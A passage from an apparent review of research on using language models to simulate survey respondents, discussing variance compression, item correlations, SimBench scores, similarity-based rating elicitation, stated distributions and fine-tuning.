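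Over-determination can hide compression. Gemini's answers vary too little among people who share a profile, but it exaggerates the differences between profiles, which makes up for most of the missing variance. Its total variance is therefore fairly close to the human figure, at 87%, and a researcher who checked only the standard deviation on each question would miss both errors.

The exaggeration is extreme on some questions. When asked whether obedience is among the most important things for children to learn, both models produced profile-related variance 1.22 times the total variance among people. On interest in politics, by contrast, 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "Quite interested", compared with 33% of people's. One person in five said they were not at all interested, a response that made up only one in a thousand simulated answers.

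The models gave most weight to whichever fact was closest in meaning to the question, much as the models in the Lithuanian audit did with the relevance rating. When the question was about personal responsibility for climate change, caring about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 25% in people's. Country was the best predictor of people's answers. A longer profile may therefore give a model more facts to overuse without making it better at predicting individuals.

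The answers to different questions were also too closely related. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent dimensions a set of answers has. For k questions it equals

k² / (sum of all squared correlations in the k × k table)

For k questions, the ratio is k if they are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. With 15 questions, it was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. By the formula, these ratios imply a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 in people and between 0.36 and 0.38 in the models.

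Measurement error in the human answers, which no profile can predict, would not fully explain the gap between humans and models even if it made up half of the human variance. The profile would then predict only 38% of the rest, compared with 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. A more serious concern is that the prompt always listed the person's values last, just before the question, which may have encouraged the models to rely on them. The study also tested only two models, neither of them among the strongest available in late 2026.

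### How much noise a simulated sample needs

Adding random numbers to every answer could fix the standard deviation, so a remedy that increases spread may have added only noise. But some noise is necessary because the profile leaves 81% of the human variance unexplained, and a realistic sample has to contain that variation too.

The European figures show how much this reduces individual accuracy. The best prediction from a profile is the average answer of people who share it, which correlates with a person's actual answer at √0.192, or about 0.44. A perfect simulator that draws an answer at random from people with the same profile would reach a correlation of only 0.19. The drawn and actual answers share only the part that the profile predicts, so their covariance is 0.192, which is also their correlation because both have a variance of 1.

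Gemini's answers correlated with those of the matched person at 0.28 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26. Both correlations were higher than the perfect simulator's would be and lower than the best prediction's. Correlation with individuals alone therefore doesn't prove that a simulated sample is realistic or unrealistic, because no single set of answers can have the full human spread and also be the best guess for each person.

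Simulated answers that vary as much as human answers must also preserve the differences between groups and the correlations between one person's answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* includes a baseline that deliberately ignores these correlations by drawing each answer at random from the human shares for that item, independently of the person's other answers. On scales where 1 is a perfect match, the baseline scores 0.997 for the distributions and 0.011 for the correlations between items. *Probable but Not Valid* found a milder version of this problem when it drew answers independently from decision models' probabilities.

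The audit also tested an instruction telling six models to use the full scale and answer with the natural variability of a real person. The standard deviation across each simulated person's answers rose from 0.82 to 0.99, closer to the human 1.19. But the correlations between items did not become more human, and their match with the human correlations fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.66. Showing the models three real people's completed questionnaires had almost no effect on either measure.

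### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, set aside individuals and tested whether models can predict the answer shares of a group. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and economic choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. The basic score is

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even spread))

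Here TV is total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than giving every option the same share scores 0.

Suppose 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choose the five options. An even spread is 0.20 away from them. A model that predicts 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5% is 0.10 away and scores 50. A model that puts everything on the middle option is 0.60 away and scores −200, so the score punishes collapse heavily. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people's answers are spread evenly.)

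Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8, the highest of 45 models. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6, and ten models scored below 0. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. An even spread of answers is an easy baseline to beat on questions where most people agree. In Moon and colleagues' noodle study, the pooled human answers were a much harder baseline.

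Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction training. The trained versions did up to 40 points better on questions where people largely agreed, but worse on those where people were most divided. This fits the idea that instruction training teaches a model to settle on one good answer, which helps when most people give the same one. The comparison is confounded, though, because the scores came from token probabilities before training and from stated percentages after it.

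Describing a specific group in the prompt didn't improve the predictions. On questions where groups differed most, the top five models all scored lower for specific groups than for the general population, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice, at nearly 10 points.

### Turning free text into ratings

One remedy is to avoid asking the model for a number. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues at the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, 2025) tested this on 57 surveys about new personal care products, with 9,300 human respondents. When asked to rate from 1 to 5 how likely a described customer was to buy a product, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly answered 3, while people mostly answered 4 or 5.

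In the new method, the model writes a short reply, such as that it would probably buy the product because it is easy to use. A second program, an embedding model, turns the reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and measures how similar the reply is to each. The lowest similarity is subtracted from all five, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

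share of option r = (similarity to statement r − lowest similarity) / (sum of these differences)

For example, similarities of 0.50, 0.54, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.64 become shares of 0%, 9%, 23%, 36% and 32%. Maier and colleagues average the shares over six sets of reference statements.

This procedure creates spread by itself. If every simulated customer wrote the same sentence, the sample in the example would still use four options and have a standard deviation of 0.95. The objection about noise therefore applies, but the study's own comparisons help to answer it. In the Gemini results below, the distribution match is 1 minus the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, and the ranking match is the correlation between simulated and human product averages, as a percentage of the correlation between two halves of the human sample.

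| Method | Distribution match | Ranking match |
|---|---|---|
| Number given directly | 0.39 | about 80% |
| Free text, which the same model converts to one number | 0.59 | about 90% |
| Free text, converted by similarity | 0.80 | about 90% |
| Free text, converted by similarity, no customer description | 0.91 | 50% |

About half of the improvement in the distribution came before the similarity step, when the model wrote a reply and then converted it to a single number. That half can't be spread added by the similarity step, although the conversion prompt also included examples of how to rate replies. The similarity step improved the distribution further but left the ranking about the same, as we would expect if it mainly added noise.

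The last row is the strongest evidence that a matching distribution isn't enough. Without any description of the customer, the simulated answers matched people's distribution better than before and had the same average and spread across products, but they were much worse at showing which products people preferred. The direct ratings had a very unrealistic distribution, yet their occasional 2s and 4s ranked the products fairly well.

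Maier and colleagues also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the match could be worse elsewhere. In one trial with a different question, about the product's relevance, new statements gave a distribution match of 0.81. The two main measures don't test whether individual customers got the right answers, or whether answers to different questions correlate as people's do.

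### Asking for the distribution

A researcher can also ask the model how a population would answer, as Jang and colleagues did. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this. They used 144 moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from −4 to 4, and questions about family values from a survey in 32 countries.

As a baseline, Dillion and colleagues asked the model for a single rating 500 times. They also tried asking it for the percentage of people choosing each option, or for the mean and standard deviation. They converted the mean and standard deviation into percentages using a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. They also averaged the distributions from these two methods.

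On the moral scenarios, asking a model how the population would answer generally came closer to people's answers than sampling the model repeatedly. The best format depended on the model. GPT-5 did best with percentages, alone or averaged with the bell curve, while GPT-3.5 did poorly with percentages and best with a mean and standard deviation. Qwen-3-32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. SimBench similarly found that instruction-tuned models' stated percentages were closer to people's answers than their token probabilities were.

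A mean and standard deviation can't describe every distribution. If half the population rates an action −4 and the other half rates it 4, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 4. A bell curve with those values peaks at 0 and gives a substantial share to the ratings between the extremes, which nobody chose. Percentages for each rating can represent this split. Dillion and colleagues also tried asking for the positions of two peaks, but this only sometimes helped.

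The objection about noise is easier to test here than with simulated people. If the stated spread were arbitrary, it would be no larger on items that divide people than on other items. Dillion and colleagues found that models predicted human variability relatively well, though they were poor at predicting their own errors. A useful baseline assigns every item the average standard deviation, and a model that predicts the spread more accurately than this has some information about where people disagree.

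Stated percentages still don't show how items correlate or how individuals answer. To test individual predictions, Dillion and colleagues also had Llama-3.3-70B answer as 16,000 survey participants. Its answers correlated with the participants' answers at 0.28, but this figure pools 36 questions with different averages. A model can get a positive correlation by agreeing more with statements that most people agree with, even if its answers don't distinguish one person from another. Testing whether it predicts differences between people requires calculating the correlation across people within each question.

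### Fine-tuning on human answers

The third remedy is to train the model further on real survey answers, which in principle addresses both compression and over-determination. The usual training method rewards a model for giving a high probability to the option a person chose. The average reward is highest when the model's probabilities match the real shares among people with the same profile. A model that learned these shares would include the right amount of disagreement and give each fact in the profile its proper weight.

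The model could still get the correlations between answers wrong. If it learns each question separately, independent draws will again lose the connection between one person's answers. The training examples would need to include the person's earlier answers, so that each new answer can depend on them.

SimBench offers only indirect evidence, from Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on a large collection of laboratory experiments, Psych-101, rather than on surveys. Centaur scored 8.5 on SimBench, better than the Llama model it started from but well below the 16.6 of a version with ordinary instruction training. It kept the original model's ability to represent questions on which people disagree, which instruction training tends to weaken. Fine-tuning is therefore promising for preserving the spread of answers, but this result doesn't show that training on survey answers would make a model's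 answers spread across the options as people's do.

A fine-tuned model has also been trained on human data, so a fair comparison is with a simple statistical method fitted to the same data. *Plausible but Not Valid* includes such a method, a Gaussian copula, which reproduces the answer shares for each item and the correlations between items. Fitted to the answers of the 163 employees outside the simulated group, it scored 0.824 on the audit's overall measure. The best language model scored 0.814, and the real answers of the 100 employees being simulated scored 0.886. A fine-tuned model would have to beat the copula on new people to justify the effort. It would be more useful still if it worked on new questions, for which the copula has no answers to fit.

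### When the distribution is enough

A good match on the distribution is enough when the researcher only wants to know how many people will choose each option on a single item. A questionnaire designer might want to find items that nearly everyone will answer the same way, since those items reveal little about differences between people. Someone planning a survey could use the predicted standard deviation to decide how many people to ask. In both cases, the model should already have predicted answers to similar questions well in the same population, because a good match on questions about shampoo is little evidence that the model will match attitudes to immigration.

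Other uses require more:

| Use | What else has to match |
|---|---|
| Choosing between products or messages | The order of their averages |
| Comparing groups | The distribution within each group |
| Developing a scale, or studying how attitudes are related | The correlations between items |
| Predicting what a particular person will say | That person's own answers |

The evidence on whether models reproduce differences between groups depends on which groups are compared. The Lithuanian audit changed one fact in a profile at a time. Changing someone from a non-manager to a manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the person's gender moved them by only 0.06, and the real men and women didn't differ significantly. But the European study found that models greatly exaggerate how much answers vary with the whole profile,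 especially with people's values. A simulated comparison may therefore misstate the size of a difference even when it gets the direction right.

Simulated answers are riskier to use for studying relationships between attitudes. The audit used them to fit an equation that predicts work performance from attitudes to change and engagement, then tested it on real employees. An equation fitted to other real employees explained 28% of the variance. Equations fitted to four models' answers did as well or better, but those fitted to the answers of 20 of the 37 models predicted worse than guessing the average. These 20 included MiniMax M3, which had the best overall score in the audit. Some of these failures may come from simulated averages that were too high or too low rather than from wrong relationships.
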